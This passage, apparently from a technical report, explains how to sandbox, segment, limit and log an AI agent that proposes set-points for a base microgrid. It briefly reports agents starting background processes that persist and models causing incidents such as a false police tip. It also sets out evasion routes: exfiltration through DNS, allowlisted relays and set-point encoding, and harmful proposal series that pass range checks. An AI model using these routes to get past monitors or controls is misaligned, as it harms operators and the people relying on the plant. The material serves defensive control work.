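The next test measured Redis, a fast database, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and took the median of five runs. Redis handled 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it ran at about 76 per cent of the unsandboxed rate. Sandlock was slower when its supervisor had to handle each network message, with a short exchange taking 55 microseconds instead of 20. The same exchange took 19 microseconds in Docker.

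Wang and Zheng also tried ten actions, some permitted and some forbidden, and Sandlock handled all ten correctly. This shows that the rules work as written, but it is little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, and its developers recommend a microVM when hostile programs from different customers share a machine.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40 per cent slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly have noticed. Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock on a development board that only approximates the Arm hardware it is designed for. File operations and short network messages lost less than 15 per cent in performance, but the amount of data Airlock could move per second fell by 51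 to 70 per cent.

Start-up time matters for a coding agent. If it ran 60 commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, it would spend 18 seconds of every minute waiting. The microgrid agent starts once every five minutes, so a microVM would add only about 29 seconds a day. Each run handles 400 readings of 8 bytes each, or 3.2 kilobytes, so even Airlock's loss of network speed wouldn't matter. Operators of this kind of system have little reason to accept a weaker boundary for speed.

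### How many people run a sandbox at all

Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Among those 68, 26 (38.2 per cent) currently ran a sandbox, 7 (10.3 per cent) had stopped and 35 (51.5 per cent) had never used one. Of the 35, who could give more than one reason, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

He expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower, because he recruited people through his own contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. The share might also be higher, because 7 of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, and counting them would raise it to just under half. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the survey shows little more than that many technically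 skilled people run agents without separate isolation. It provides no evidence about utilities or armed forces.

Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 disliked having to set everything up from scratch, 8 had trouble with networking and 7 with sharing files, but only 4 found the sandbox slow. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, to address the first three problems. It passed 19 of his 23 tests, as did Docker Sandboxes, while three other products passed 12. He designed and ran the tests himself, and they cover convenience features rather than resistance to attack. He gives no start-up or speed figures and says SideKernel has had no formal security review.

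An operator should still take the complaints seriously, because engineers who find a sandbox awkward will ask for exceptions. The microgrid agent is easier to accommodate than a coding agent because it needs the same few files and connections every time.

### Why files and network both need limits

Prasakis describes two boundaries. The first, between the sandbox and its host, protects the host's files and programs. The second, between the sandbox and every other machine, protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from the agent.

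If a sandbox limits only files, the agent can send out anything it can read. It can also ask another machine to change a file that it can't change itself. If a sandbox limits only the network, the agent can write to a shared folder, and a program with network access may then send the file out or run it. In the earlier example, a maintenance job ran every script in the folder where the agent saved its reports, and because that job ran outside the agent's firewall, even a perfect firewall would have made no difference.

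The two limits also let a team split a task into stages that run in separate sandboxes. Wang and Zheng describe the danger of combining private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders. The team can run the stage that reads untrusted text without network access, and the stage with network access doesn't have to receive that text. The sandboxes don't control what one stage passes to the next, so a misled stage could still pass on false data in the correct format.

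### A single monitored way out

The safest default is to block all outbound traffic. A firewall can do this, but Ghosh goes further and gives the microVM no network card. Its programs can communicate only with a gateway on the host, over a virtual connection, so a mistake in the firewall rules can't give the sandbox a direct route to the internet.

Ghosh's gateway has an allowlist of destinations, each with a name and a port. When a program requests a connection, the gateway first checks the list. It then looks up the destination's numerical address and refuses addresses that belong to the host, the internal network or the cloud provider's administrative services. It connects to the address it has just checked, because a second lookup could return a different one. Wang and Zheng deal with the same problem by looking up every permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and using those addresses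 until it closes.

Name lookups need the same control as any other traffic. Connecting to a site by name requires a Domain Name System (DNS) lookup, which may reach servers outside the organisation. The lookup can therefore carry information out even if the firewall blocks the connection itself. Many networks let lookups through without inspection because so much ordinary software needs them. In Ghosh's design, programs in the sandbox can't send lookups, and the gateway looks up a name that isn't on the allowlist only after someone has approved the connection.

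An allowlist of addresses and ports is still fairly coarse, because many sites can share one address and one site can offer both harmless and harmful functions. A gateway can also check the type of request and the page it is for, but web traffic is normally encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it first. This requires the sandbox to trust a certificate that the gateway controls. The gateway can then read everything that passes through it, which makes it a more valuable target.

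Every tool has to use this route. Pirch and colleagues recommend the same outbound limits for web browsing, email, messaging, commands and add-on programs, because an agent blocked on one channel can use another. Of the four agents they tested, only NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, filtered its network traffic this thoroughly.

Some of Ghosh's rules would need changing on a military base. His gateway always refuses private network addresses, but the microgrid agent's three destinations (the sensor database, the proposal queue and the machine that runs the model) all have private addresses. The team should permit those three addresses and refuse all others, public or private. Ghosh also lets a request for an unlisted site wait up to two minutes for a person's approval, which is sensible for a coding agent. The microgrid agent's run lasts only 40 seconds and it never needs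 a new site, so its gateway should refuse such requests at once and raise an alert.

The gateway can also be much simpler. Ghosh's whole system has about 25,600 lines of code, which is a lot to analyse as completely as Anderson's third requirement demands. The microgrid's gateway could accept 12 numbers from the agent, check that they are whole percentages and write the message to the queue itself. The agent could then add nothing else to the message, and an engineer could read the entire program in an afternoon.

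### Environments that last for one task

A single-use environment starts from an approved image, is used for one task and is then deleted. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that get a new sandbox for each task, with its own copy of the files, network restrictions and resource limits, so that one run can't contaminate another. This is close to Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls.

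It also removes most of the persistence mechanisms that an auditor would have to look for. *Caging the Agents* mentions earlier case studies in which agents started background processes that kept running. In a microVM that the host destroys after 60 seconds, such a process would last a minute at most, and a new scheduled job or start-up script would disappear too. Ghosh makes the system files read-only and keeps other temporary changes in memory, so those changes vanish when the microVM stops. Changes to the user's project leave the microVM only as a list of proposed edits, and a separate program must allow every file before the host writes any.

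The agent's outputs remain in the proposal queue after a microVM is replaced. Any change to the image carries over to every new microVM, so the host has to check the image's hash before each start. A bad input in the database also persists, because the next microVM reads the same database.

Prasakis gave SideKernel a save command that keeps installed software and settings for future sandboxes. His users wanted this, and it may be a reasonable choice for a programmer's own laptop. The team should leave such a feature out of the microgrid's sandbox, because it would let one faulty run affect all later ones.

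If a run sets off an alarm, the host should save the microVM's memory and disk as evidence before destroying it.

### The microgrid's sandbox, decision by decision

The team could make its decisions in this order:

1. List what has to cross the boundary. The 400 readings and the model's answers go in, and prompts and 12 set-points go out. A team that picks a product first tends to discover these needs later and add them as exceptions.
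2. Decide how much the agent might control. Prasakis assumes that it has full control of everything inside the sandbox and says that the cause doesn't matter. The microgrid team should assume the same.
3. Choose the boundary. Here it is a microVM on a physical server that does no other work for the base.
4. Put the supervising software outside the microVM. This includes the timer, the gateway, the log writer, the credentials and the program that stops the agent.
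5. Limit the files. The image and settings are read-only, the agent gets a small temporary folder in memory, and no folder on the host is visible from inside.
6. Limit the network to the gateway and its three destinations.
7. Set the lifetime and resources. The host starts a new microVM every five minutes, destroys it after 60 seconds at the latest, and caps its memory and processor time so that it can't starve the log writer.
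8. Decide what happens when something fails. If the gateway, the log writer or the microVM stops working, no proposal goes out and the generators run on standard settings.

The fifth column of the table is the main reason to choose a microVM. In a container, one flaw in the Linux kernel could expose the gateway, the credentials and the log writer on the same host, whereas in a microVM it would expose only one short-lived machine that holds no passwords. The harness is an ordinary Python program, so it should run in a microVM without changes, but it would probably need rewriting for WebAssembly. gVisor would be a reasonable choice if the server couldn't run virtual machines.

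Two confidential virtual machines would offer more protection, particularly if the agent ran on a cloud provider's computers. But Airlock is a research prototype and has no version yet for AMD or Intel processors. The base owns its server and can restrict who administers it, so a proven microVM on dedicated hardware seems the better choice for now. The team would have to trust the host completely, which is one reason to run nothing else on it.

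Inside the microVM, the team can add seccomp and Landlock rules, which would add about 5 milliseconds to each run. These rules would stop many faults from reaching the outer boundary, and an attempt to break the rules would give the team an early warning. They protect less well than the microVM, because an agent that took over the inner kernel could switch them off.

The sandbox ends at the proposal queue, so the equipment that reads the queue needs its own protection. The team also has to test whether the finished sandbox isolates the processes inside it, since even a good design can be configured incorrectly.

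### Common failures and their signs

Many failures come from a connection or file that somebody added for a good reason. One example is a tool server, a separate program that runs tools for an agent. Pirch and colleagues found that IronClaw used its WebAssembly sandbox for tools that the agent called directly, but not for tools called through such a server. This breaks Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. On the microgrid, this could happen if a vendor supplied weather forecasts through a tool server with its own internet access. The usual sign is an effect, such as a changed file or a connection from the tool server's account, that has no matching entry in the gateway's records. The team should list every program that accepts requests from the sandbox and give each one its own limits.

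Credentials often get into a sandbox through a shared folder. An engineer looking for a fault might make a home folder visible inside the microVM and forget that it contains a key to the log server. When Ghosh's software copies a project into the microVM, it leaves out files that commonly hold credentials, such as private keys and password files. That helps, but a filter based on file names will miss a password in an ordinary text file. The team can search for keys from inside the sandbox, using the agent's own account. It can also leave a fake key there that opens nothing and raises an alert when somebody tries it. If a real credential is used from any machine other than the gateway, somebody has probably copied it.

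An allowlisted site may pass data on to others. Ghosh gives the example of a server that fetches software packages at a client's request and could relay information from the sandbox in the process. His gateway limits which sites the agent can contact but doesn't check what the agent sends them. Because this traffic is permitted, the team has to look for unusual amounts, times or types of request. It is safer to copy the needed packages to an internal server that can't contact the internet, and to permit only that server.

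Exceptions also tend to stay in place after they are needed. During an update, an engineer may open a connection to a vendor's site and plan to close it the next day. If the microgrid team added two such exceptions a month and never removed any, the exceptions would outnumber the three original rules by the end of the second month. Signs of this buildup include rules without an owner or an end date, and rules that no traffic has used for weeks. Every exception should expire automatically, as the agent's emergency permissions do, and an engineer who still needs it can ask again. Software can also withdraw access between stages of a task. For example, Wang and Zheng's tool can allow network access while a program installs what it needs and remove it before untrusted code starts.

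Some sandboxes start with less protection than the operator thinks. If the kernel lacks a feature, the software may print a warning and run without it, and operators can miss the warning because the agent works normally. Sandlock does not start on an old kernel, which is inconvenient, but the operator learns of the problem the same day. For other products, the team should record which protections were active at each start and treat any missing one as a failed start.

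## Separating the AI from the physical equipment

The microgrid agent's sandbox ends at the proposal queue. The generators, the batteries and their controllers are on the other side, and many of them are older and far simpler than the agent's server. Engineers protect this equipment by restricting which machines can send it messages. They also leave the final check on every command to a device that is simpler than an AI and easier to test.

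### The Purdue model

Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. The model sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. The last column lists the uses of AI that CISA and its partners give for each level in their December 2025 advisory guide.

| Level | Equipment | On the microgrid | Uses of AI |
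|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move or switch something | Voltage sensors, fuel valves, breakers | Source of data for models elsewhere |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller on each generator and battery | Small, ready-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The microgrid controller and the duty engineer's screen | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble |
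| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The sensor database and the agent | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, fuel purchasing | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of exported plant data |

NIST advises setting firewalls so that each level can communicate only with the levels next to it. The base's email server at level 4 then has no direct route to a generator's controller at level 1. NIST also suggests making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic, which many plants don't do. A buffer network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), often sits between levels 3 and 4. Both sides can reach its servers, so neither has to connect to the other directly.

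The microgrid agent needs readings from the whole site, so it belongs at level 3 even though it uses a language model. If a vendor's cloud hosted the model, every proposal would depend on a connection through the business network and the internet. The base would lose the agent in the kind of emergency it built the microgrid for.

### Zones and conduits

Purdue levels group equipment by function, but two machines at the same level may deserve very different amounts of trust. At level 3, the agent might share a network with the sensor database and a contractor's laptop, and a rule about neighbouring levels would not limit how the three interact.

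IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial security, deals with this by dividing a network according to risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a zone as a set of assets grouped by risk, and a conduit as the communication between two zones. The International Society of Automation publishes the same series in the United States, and its edition of part 3-2 (ISA, 2020) requires the owner to define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk of each, set a target security level for each and document the result. Cisco, a network equipment maker, explains in a paper on the standard that every asset has to be in a zone. An agent that somebody installed without telling the security team would therefore show up as an asset without a zone, provided the inventory included it.

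Security levels run from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against attackers with specialist skills and large resources. The owner compares the target level with the level the equipment can achieve. If the microgrid's control zone has a target of 3 and its old controllers can reach only level 1, the conduit leading to them has to supply the missing protection.

The scale was written with human attackers in mind, so it has no obvious level for an AI agent. The team already assumes the agent may control everything in its sandbox, so they should also plan for the agent controlling its whole zone.

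The microgrid could have five zones: the business network, the agent with its model and database, a small buffer that holds the proposal queue, the control equipment, and the safety equipment. Readings go from the control equipment to the database. Twelve numbers go from the agent to the buffer, and from there to the microgrid controller. The agent's zone has no conduit to the safety equipment. An auditor can compare this list with the connections that the network equipment records.

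### Sending data out instead of letting the AI in

CISA and its partners prefer that the control network push out copies of the data an AI needs, so the AI never has standing access to the control equipment. If the AI logged in to get the data itself, it would need an account and an open port on that equipment, and anyone who took over the AI could use both. For data going to a business network, CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers and a staging area whose use staff can audit.

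This fully solves the problem for an AI that only predicts when a generator will need repair. An agent that controls something also needs a way to send its decisions back. On the microgrid, the controller can fetch them by opening a connection to the buffer every five minutes, reading 12 numbers and closing the connection, so no machine outside the control zone can start a connection into the zone. A harmful number can still get in this way, so the controller has to check what it fetches.

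A vendor can also bring AI into the control zone without the operator intending it. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise operators to demand details in the contract, ask whether the product works without the vendor's cloud, and insist on being able to turn AI features off. Without these precautions, a replacement generator controller with its own model would put a second AI at level 1, below every limit the team had designed for the first.

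### One-way links

A data diode uses hardware to restrict traffic to one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software change can make it send anything back. A firewall rule that permits only outgoing connections is weaker, because replies still come in over those connections and somebody can change the rule.

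NIST suggests that a one-way link between levels 2 and 3 may protect everything at level 2 and below from an incident higher up. On the microgrid, this link would carry readings from the control zone to the sensor database. Even an agent that took over the database could not use that link to reach a controller.

A diode is also awkward to use because the receiver can't reply. Ordinary network connections rely on the receiver to confirm that data arrived. Across a diode, the sender has to number and repeat its messages, and the receiver raises an alarm when a number is missing. If the link fails, the database still contains the last values it received, so it has to show how old they are. Otherwise, the agent may base its plans on readings that are hours out of date.

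A data diode doesn't check the data it carries, and one that carries readings out doesn't protect the separate path that brings set-points in. If a vendor describes a control network as isolated because it has a data diode, an auditor should ask how commands reach the network.

### Links between classification levels

Armed forces keep unclassified and secret information on separate networks and use cross-domain devices to move selected data between them. Such a device typically combines one-way links with a filter called a guard, which unpacks each message, checks every field against a fixed format, builds a new message from the permitted values and discards everything else. Numbers are easy to check this way, but free text is much harder, so a person may have to review it before release. In the United States, the NSA runs the programme that evaluates these devices.

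Secrecy and safe control can require information to flow in opposite directions. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, which researchers developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s, a program may read from its own classification level or below and write to its own level or above, so information can move up to the secret network but not down. Operators of an industrial plant want information to leave the control network easily and very little to enter it.

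Suppose the base put the microgrid agent on a secret network so that it could use planned troop movements to predict demand for power. The readings could go up through a diode, but the set-points would have to come down to unclassified control equipment, and they could carry secrets just as they could carry a key out of the sandbox. A guard could round each set-point to steps of 5 per cent, leaving 21 possible values. Twelve set-points could still leak 12 × log₂ 21, or about 53 bits, per round, which is enough for a short message every few minutes and adds up to roughly 15,000 bits a day.

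It would be simpler to keep the agent on an unclassified network and have an officer release a demand forecast to it. The forecast would still reveal that something was planned, though an officer would at least have decided to release it.

### Controllers that can't check who sent a command

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, is a general guide that isn't specific to AI. On the microgrid, zero trust means not trusting a set-point just because it arrived through the approved queue. The December guide mostly covers where to put the AI, and the April guide adds what to do when the equipment next to it lacks adequate defenses of its own.

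Much industrial equipment can't distinguish an engineer's command from an intruder's. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small, rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Many PLCs receive commands in the Modbus protocol, which dates from 1979. A basic Modbus write message contains a device address, a code for the operation, a memory location and a value. It has no field for a password or signature that would let the controller verify the sender.

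Newer protocols add signatures, but an old PLC may lack the memory and speed to verify them. A controller that repeats its loop every 20 milliseconds would fall ten loops behind if it needed 200 milliseconds to verify a signature. The manufacturer often builds the application and operating system as one unit, so the owner can't add a separate checking program. CISA and its partners warn that even testing an old device with an ordinary network scan may knock it offline.

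They therefore recommend building protection around the device, for example:

- A gateway in front of an old controller can verify signatures and pass on only approved commands.
- People connect from outside through a single hardened computer, called a jump host, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
- The plant's accounts stay separate from the office's, so a stolen office password doesn't work on a generator.
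- On controllers that support it, the owner can set read and write permissions for individual data points.

CISA and its partners generally give signing messages priority over encrypting them. Confirming that a command is genuine matters more than hiding a fuel reading, and if messages are left unencrypted, an expired certificate doesn't have to stop the plant.

Experts differ on how far down the control levels to apply zero trust. NIST thinks it may be impractical on PLCs and suggests applying it at level 3 and above. A 2024 paper from a cybersecurity alliance within ISA recommends keeping it away from essential functions, which maintain safety and keep the equipment available. CISA and its partners would apply it at lower levels than NIST but insist on emergency access that no security check can block. NIST may change its position, since it began revising its OT guide in January 2026 (*Pre-Draft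 Call for Comments*, 2026).

For the microgrid, these views are easier to reconcile than they look. The gateway can apply strict checks to the agent's path, while the engineer's panel on each generator works without the gateway. If the gateway breaks, the engineer can still control the generators after the agent loses its influence.

### Advice, limited control and direct control

An AI can advise a person, act within limits that a separate controller enforces, or command the equipment directly. The delays below are illustrative figures for the microgrid.

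| Arrangement | Benefit | Delay | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and a person acts | Staff get an analysis of all 400 sensor points, and the controls stay as they were | Two minutes or more, longer if the engineer is busy | A person follows convincing bad advice, or misses a danger that the AI also missed |
| The AI acts within enforced limits | Small adjustments day and night without waiting for staff | About 40 seconds for the agent's run, plus a fraction of a second for the check | The most harmful series of set-points that the limits allow |
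| The AI acts directly | It can also make changes that fixed limits would refuse | About 40 seconds | Anything the equipment can do before a safety system stops it |

Speed is a weak reason to give the agent direct control, because removing the check would save less than a second out of 40. A language-model agent would also be too slow for tasks where a second matters. Supply and demand on a small electrical network can go out of balance in a fraction of a second, and the generators' own controllers correct this automatically. The agent only decides how the machines share the load over the next five minutes.

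Small predictive models at level 1, by contrast, can produce an output in milliseconds and have few enough inputs that engineers can test them much more thoroughly. Even so, putting a fixed limit behind them takes little extra work.

An AI that only gives advice depends on people having the time and knowledge to judge that advice, even though this looks like the safest arrangement. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare an AI's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a model checks each of the 12 machines once a day, or 4,380 checks a year, and four of those checks coincide with a real fault. If it detects 90 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the checks on healthy machines, staff get about 4 real alarms and 44 false ones a year. With so many false alarms, staff could easily start ignoring all of them within months.

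The opposite problem is staff who rely on the AI so much that they forget how to run the plant. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as readings from a separate vibration sensor or what they see and hear themselves.

The agencies hold people responsible for safety in every arrangement, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They advise limiting active control without a person involved, but do not ban it outright. They are especially wary of an AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Where an AI changes the control logic (the controller's own program), they want points at which a person can intervene.

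The microgrid agent does not need to change control logic. Enforced limits are appropriate for its routine set-points, but an engineer should decide on the rare actions that would cut power to a building.

### Safety systems that don't depend on the AI

A safety system detects a few dangerous conditions and responds to them independently of the normal controls. On the microgrid, a relay opens a breaker when the current is too high, a trip stops a generator that spins too fast, and a battery disconnects when its cells overheat. Each of these protections should have its own sensor and logic, and none should accept commands from the agent or from the controller that checks the agent's proposals.

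A second layer of protection is less useful if a single fault can disable both layers. Suppose a dangerous command gets past the controller once every 100 days, and the safety system fails to respond to one in 1,000 of these commands. An accident would then happen about once every 100,000 days, or 274 years. Now suppose both systems run on one server, and once every 10,000 days a fault there sends a dangerous command and disables the safety system. The combined rate would be 1/100,000 + 1/10,000 per day, or about one accident every 25 years. Improving the AI would barely change that figure, because the shared server would cause most of the accidents.

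NIST notes that safety requirements may call for physically separate equipment instead of separation by software settings. It also advises keeping the key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. In 2017, attackers used the Trisis malware, which CISA and its partners list among the tools built to attack OT, against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant had assumed that its network kept outsiders away from the controllers, and somebody had left a key switch in the programming position. Staff found the intrusion after the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

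Shutting down isn't always the safe response. An overheating generator should stop, but cutting power to the base hospital could kill patients. NIST describes fail-safe design as moving to a known state that prevents injury and damage without causing further hazards, so engineers have to choose that state for each machine and supply line.

Independent equipment can still act on a bad measurement. NIST notes that many sensors can't prove their identity, so someone could replay or alter their readings. It suggests extra checks for the most critical processes, such as a separate network that monitors the sensors. The microgrid team could start with a cheaper check. If the output readings from the 12 machines total 3,000 kilowatts and a separate meter on the main line shows 2,600, at least one measurement is wrong.

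### A rejected proposal and a silent agent

The microgrid controller is a conventional device with no AI in it. For each machine i, it stores a lowest permitted set-point Lᵢ, a highest Uᵢ, and the largest change rᵢ allowed in one round. If sᵢ is the set-point now in force and pᵢ is the agent's proposal, the controller accepts the round only if, for all 12 machines:

Lᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ Uᵢ and |pᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ rᵢ

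Generator 4 has a rated output of 500 kilowatts. While it is running, its range is 30 to 90 per cent of that, and it may change by at most 10 percentage points per round. The agent can't start or stop it. One evening might go like this:

| Time | Proposal for Generator 4 | Check | Set-point in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 60% | 5 points above the previous 55%: accepted | 60% |
| 18:05 | 66% | 6 points: accepted | 66% |
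| 18:10 | 95% | Above 90%, and a jump of 29 points: rejected, engineer alerted | 66% |
| 18:15 | 72% | 6 points above 66%: accepted | 72% |
| 18:20 | None | First missed round | 72% |
| 18:25 | None | Second missed round | 72% |
| 18:30 | None | Third missed round: fallback begins | 62% |
| 18:35 | None | Fallback continues | 52% |
| 18:40 | None | The schedule's value for this hour | 50% |

At 18:10, the controller rejects all 12 proposals because the agent calculated them together, even though 11 may look harmless. If the agent proposed raising Generator 4 by 29 points, or 145 kilowatts, and lowering a battery's output by the same amount, accepting only the battery change would leave the base 145 kilowatts short. The controller also doesn't replace the proposed 95 per cent with the nearest permitted value, because that would still follow a proposal that is probably wrong.

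The limit on change gives staff time to notice a problem. For example, moving Generator 4 from 30 to 90 per cent takes at least six rounds, or half an hour. The limit doesn't slow the response to a sudden fault, because the generators' own controllers handle such faults without the agent.

Range and rate limits can't stop every harmful series of proposals. Suppose Battery 7 stores 1,000 kilowatt-hours and can deliver 250 kilowatts. The agent could raise the battery's output by 10 points a round and empty it in about four and a half hours, and every proposal would pass. The controller therefore needs another rule, such as never letting the agent take the battery below 40 per cent charge, and it should take its own measurement of the charge. It should also compare the total of the 12 proposals with the demand it measures, which would expose an agent working from old readings.

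The controller stores all these limits. Changing one takes two people and the key switch, so an agent that can edit the equipment register can't widen them.

CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control. On the microgrid, the fallback is a schedule of hourly set-points that the agent cannot access. A conventional program writes a new schedule each evening, and the controller stores it only if it meets the same limits and an engineer approves it. Otherwise, the controller keeps the schedule it already has.

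A rejected round counts as missed, because otherwise an agent that sent only nonsense could delay the fallback forever. Waiting for three missed rounds in a row avoids needless switching. If 1 per cent of rounds fail at random, the controller would fall back almost three times a day after single misses, but only about once every nine or ten years after three in a row. A crashed server misses every round, so the controller still falls back within 15 minutes of the first miss.

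The schedule can also be wrong, for example if it was written for a mild night and there is a sudden frost. The generators' own controllers can cover small differences between demand and the forecast, but an engineer has to take over when the difference is large. If the agent has run well for two years, the engineers may never have seen the schedule in use, so the team should run the base on it for a few hours every month and have each engineer practise manual control at least twice a year.

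## Recording and reviewing what background processes do

When the microgrid controller rejects a set-point, the duty engineer knows something went wrong but not why. A sensor may have stuck, an engineer may have changed a setting, or another program may have used the agent's token. To find the cause, staff need records made at the time of the event and stored where the person or process responsible can't change them. Staff must also read those records, which many organisations find harder than collecting them.

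### Six places to record

In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action, and to monitor its outputs, reasoning and trajectory (the sequence of steps it took), National Law Review reports. The first four sources in the table are the layers that the practices name, and the last two are additions that TechRadar's contributor recommends:

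| Source | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The full prompt and output, any written reasoning, the hash of the weights | What did the model receive, and what did it propose? |
| Harness | Every tool call and refusal, the start and end of each run | Which proposals did the software carry out? |
| Host | Programs started, sensitive files opened, accounts and settings changed | What happened on the machine, whatever the harness recorded? |
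| Network | The time, destination and size of each connection, and every name lookup | Which machines exchanged data, and how much? |
| Identity provider (the service that checks logins and issues tokens) | Logins, tokens issued or refused, changes to permissions | Under whose authority did this happen? |
| System acted upon | Each request, the decision on it and the measured result | What changed in the equipment? |

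On the microgrid, the credential broker is the identity provider and the microgrid controller is the system acted upon. Suppose the controller rejects a proposal of 95 per cent for Generator 4. If the model's recorded output was 65 per cent, something changed the number between the model and the queue. If the harness has no record of sending a proposal, another program probably used the harness's access. Staff can make these comparisons quickly if every round has a number that each program copies into its records. Matching records by time is less reliable, because the clocks on two machines may differ by several seconds.

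Network records can't replace host records, because two programs on the same machine can exchange data without sending anything through the network equipment. Control SI-4 in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* requires monitoring for unauthorised local connections as well as network and remote ones.

When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps. The customer still has the logs of its own accounts, databases and equipment, and a TechRadar contributor advises using them to build a baseline of the agent's behaviour. The customer may also need the vendor's records, and the time to ask for them is when negotiating the contract. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents called for audit rights and commitments on evidence.

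### How a computer records its own activity

A busy server can make 10,000 system calls a second, or 864 million a day. Recording them all would slow the machine and make the useful records hard to find, so staff record only the most important events. For the microgrid, these are new processes, new connections, any use of administrator privileges and any attempt to change a core operation.

The Linux audit system is part of the kernel. An administrator loads a set of rules, and the kernel produces a record whenever an event matches one. A rule for the agent's settings file could be:

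-w /etc/microgrid/settings.conf -p wa -k settings-change

The first part names the file to watch. The second selects attempts to open it for writing or to change its attributes, such as its owner. The third labels the records so they are easy to find. Each record includes the time, the program, its parent process, the account and whether the kernel allowed the action. It also includes a login identifier that stays the same when a person switches to an administrator's account, so an auditor can tell apart two engineers who both worked as administrator. Normally, a process that started automatically has no login identifier.

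This record shows that a program opened the file for writing, but not what it wrote. The team has to compare the file with its approved copy to find that out.

The audit system can also lose records if they arrive faster than the logging program can store them, because a queue in the kernel fills up. The administrator decides in advance whether the kernel should then drop records silently, drop them with a warning, or halt the machine. Halting the agent's server would be tolerable on the microgrid, because the controller would fall back to its schedule, but halting would be a very bad choice for a computer that directly controls a generator.

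Another Linux feature, eBPF, lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the running kernel. The kernel checks that each program will finish and will access only the memory it is allowed to, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. These programs can filter events before recording them, so one could ignore the harness's connections to its three permitted destinations and report any other connection. Their reliability depends on where they get their information. A process can change a file name in memory after a monitor has read it but before the kernel uses it, so a good monitor reads the kernel's own copy.

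In Event Tracing for Windows, providers produce events, sessions collect them in memory and consumers read them. The Windows kernel is a provider, and applications can be too. Kernel events are usually stronger evidence, because an application's events come from its own code and may stop if somebody alters that code. A separate Windows security log can record every new process and its parent, but an administrator usually has to turn this recording on.

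All three tools depend on the kernel, so a rootkit, or anyone with full administrator's rights, can turn them off or falsify their records.

The microgrid's agent is sandboxed in a microVM with its own kernel, so the host's audit system treats the whole microVM as one process and can't record the programs inside it. The team can run a second recorder inside the microVM that passes each event to the host immediately. If the agent took over the inner kernel, that recorder's later events would be unreliable, but the earlier ones would already be on the host, and the gateway's records would still be reliable.

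### Keeping the log away from the system it describes

Under the October practices, operators should ensure that agents can't access or interfere with monitors and logs. Removing the agent's write access isn't enough if the log stays on the agent's server, where an intruder with administrator rights could edit it.

The agent's server should therefore forward each record to a separate log server as soon as the record is created. If it sent a batch every five minutes, an intruder could alter up to five minutes of records, including those that show how the intrusion began. The log server should accept new records and reject any request to change or delete existing ones. If the connection fails, the agent's server can store records and send them later. Sequence numbers make any gap obvious. A data diode works well here because the log server never has to send anything back.

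Different people should administer the two machines, with accounts that don't depend on the same central directory. Otherwise one dishonest administrator, or one stolen password, could affect both the agent and the record of what it did.

Write-once storage prevents records from being altered or deleted before a fixed date. Some products let a privileged user lift this protection early, so an auditor should ask to see that a test deletion fails even from the most privileged account. The storage also needs physical protection, since a fire can still destroy a write-once disk.

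The team also has to decide how long to keep the logs. TechRadar's contributor says that organisations typically keep them for 90 days, which can be too short for incidents involving another company's agent. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it went undetected for 72 days. With 90-day retention, a victim would have had 18 days left to find the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, and by then the records from the day of the breach would have been deleted under the same policy.

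Storage costs are rarely a good reason to delete logs so soon. A million events a day at 500 bytes each take up half a gigabyte, so 400 days would fit in 200 gigabytes. Sensitive contents are a better reason. MeriTalk reports that the NIST workshop identified a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the information in them. The microgrid's prompts are mostly numbers, but a patrol-planning agent's would be secret. The team could encrypt the prompts and require two people to unlock them, while leaving times and tool names readable for routine checks. No program should write passwords or tokens to a log.

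### A hash chain on three entries

A hash chain links each log entry to all the earlier ones, much as a security chip does with start-up components in measured boot. If m(i) is entry number i and H is a hash function, then:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). The table shows three entries with invented, shortened hashes:

| i | Entry m(i) | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
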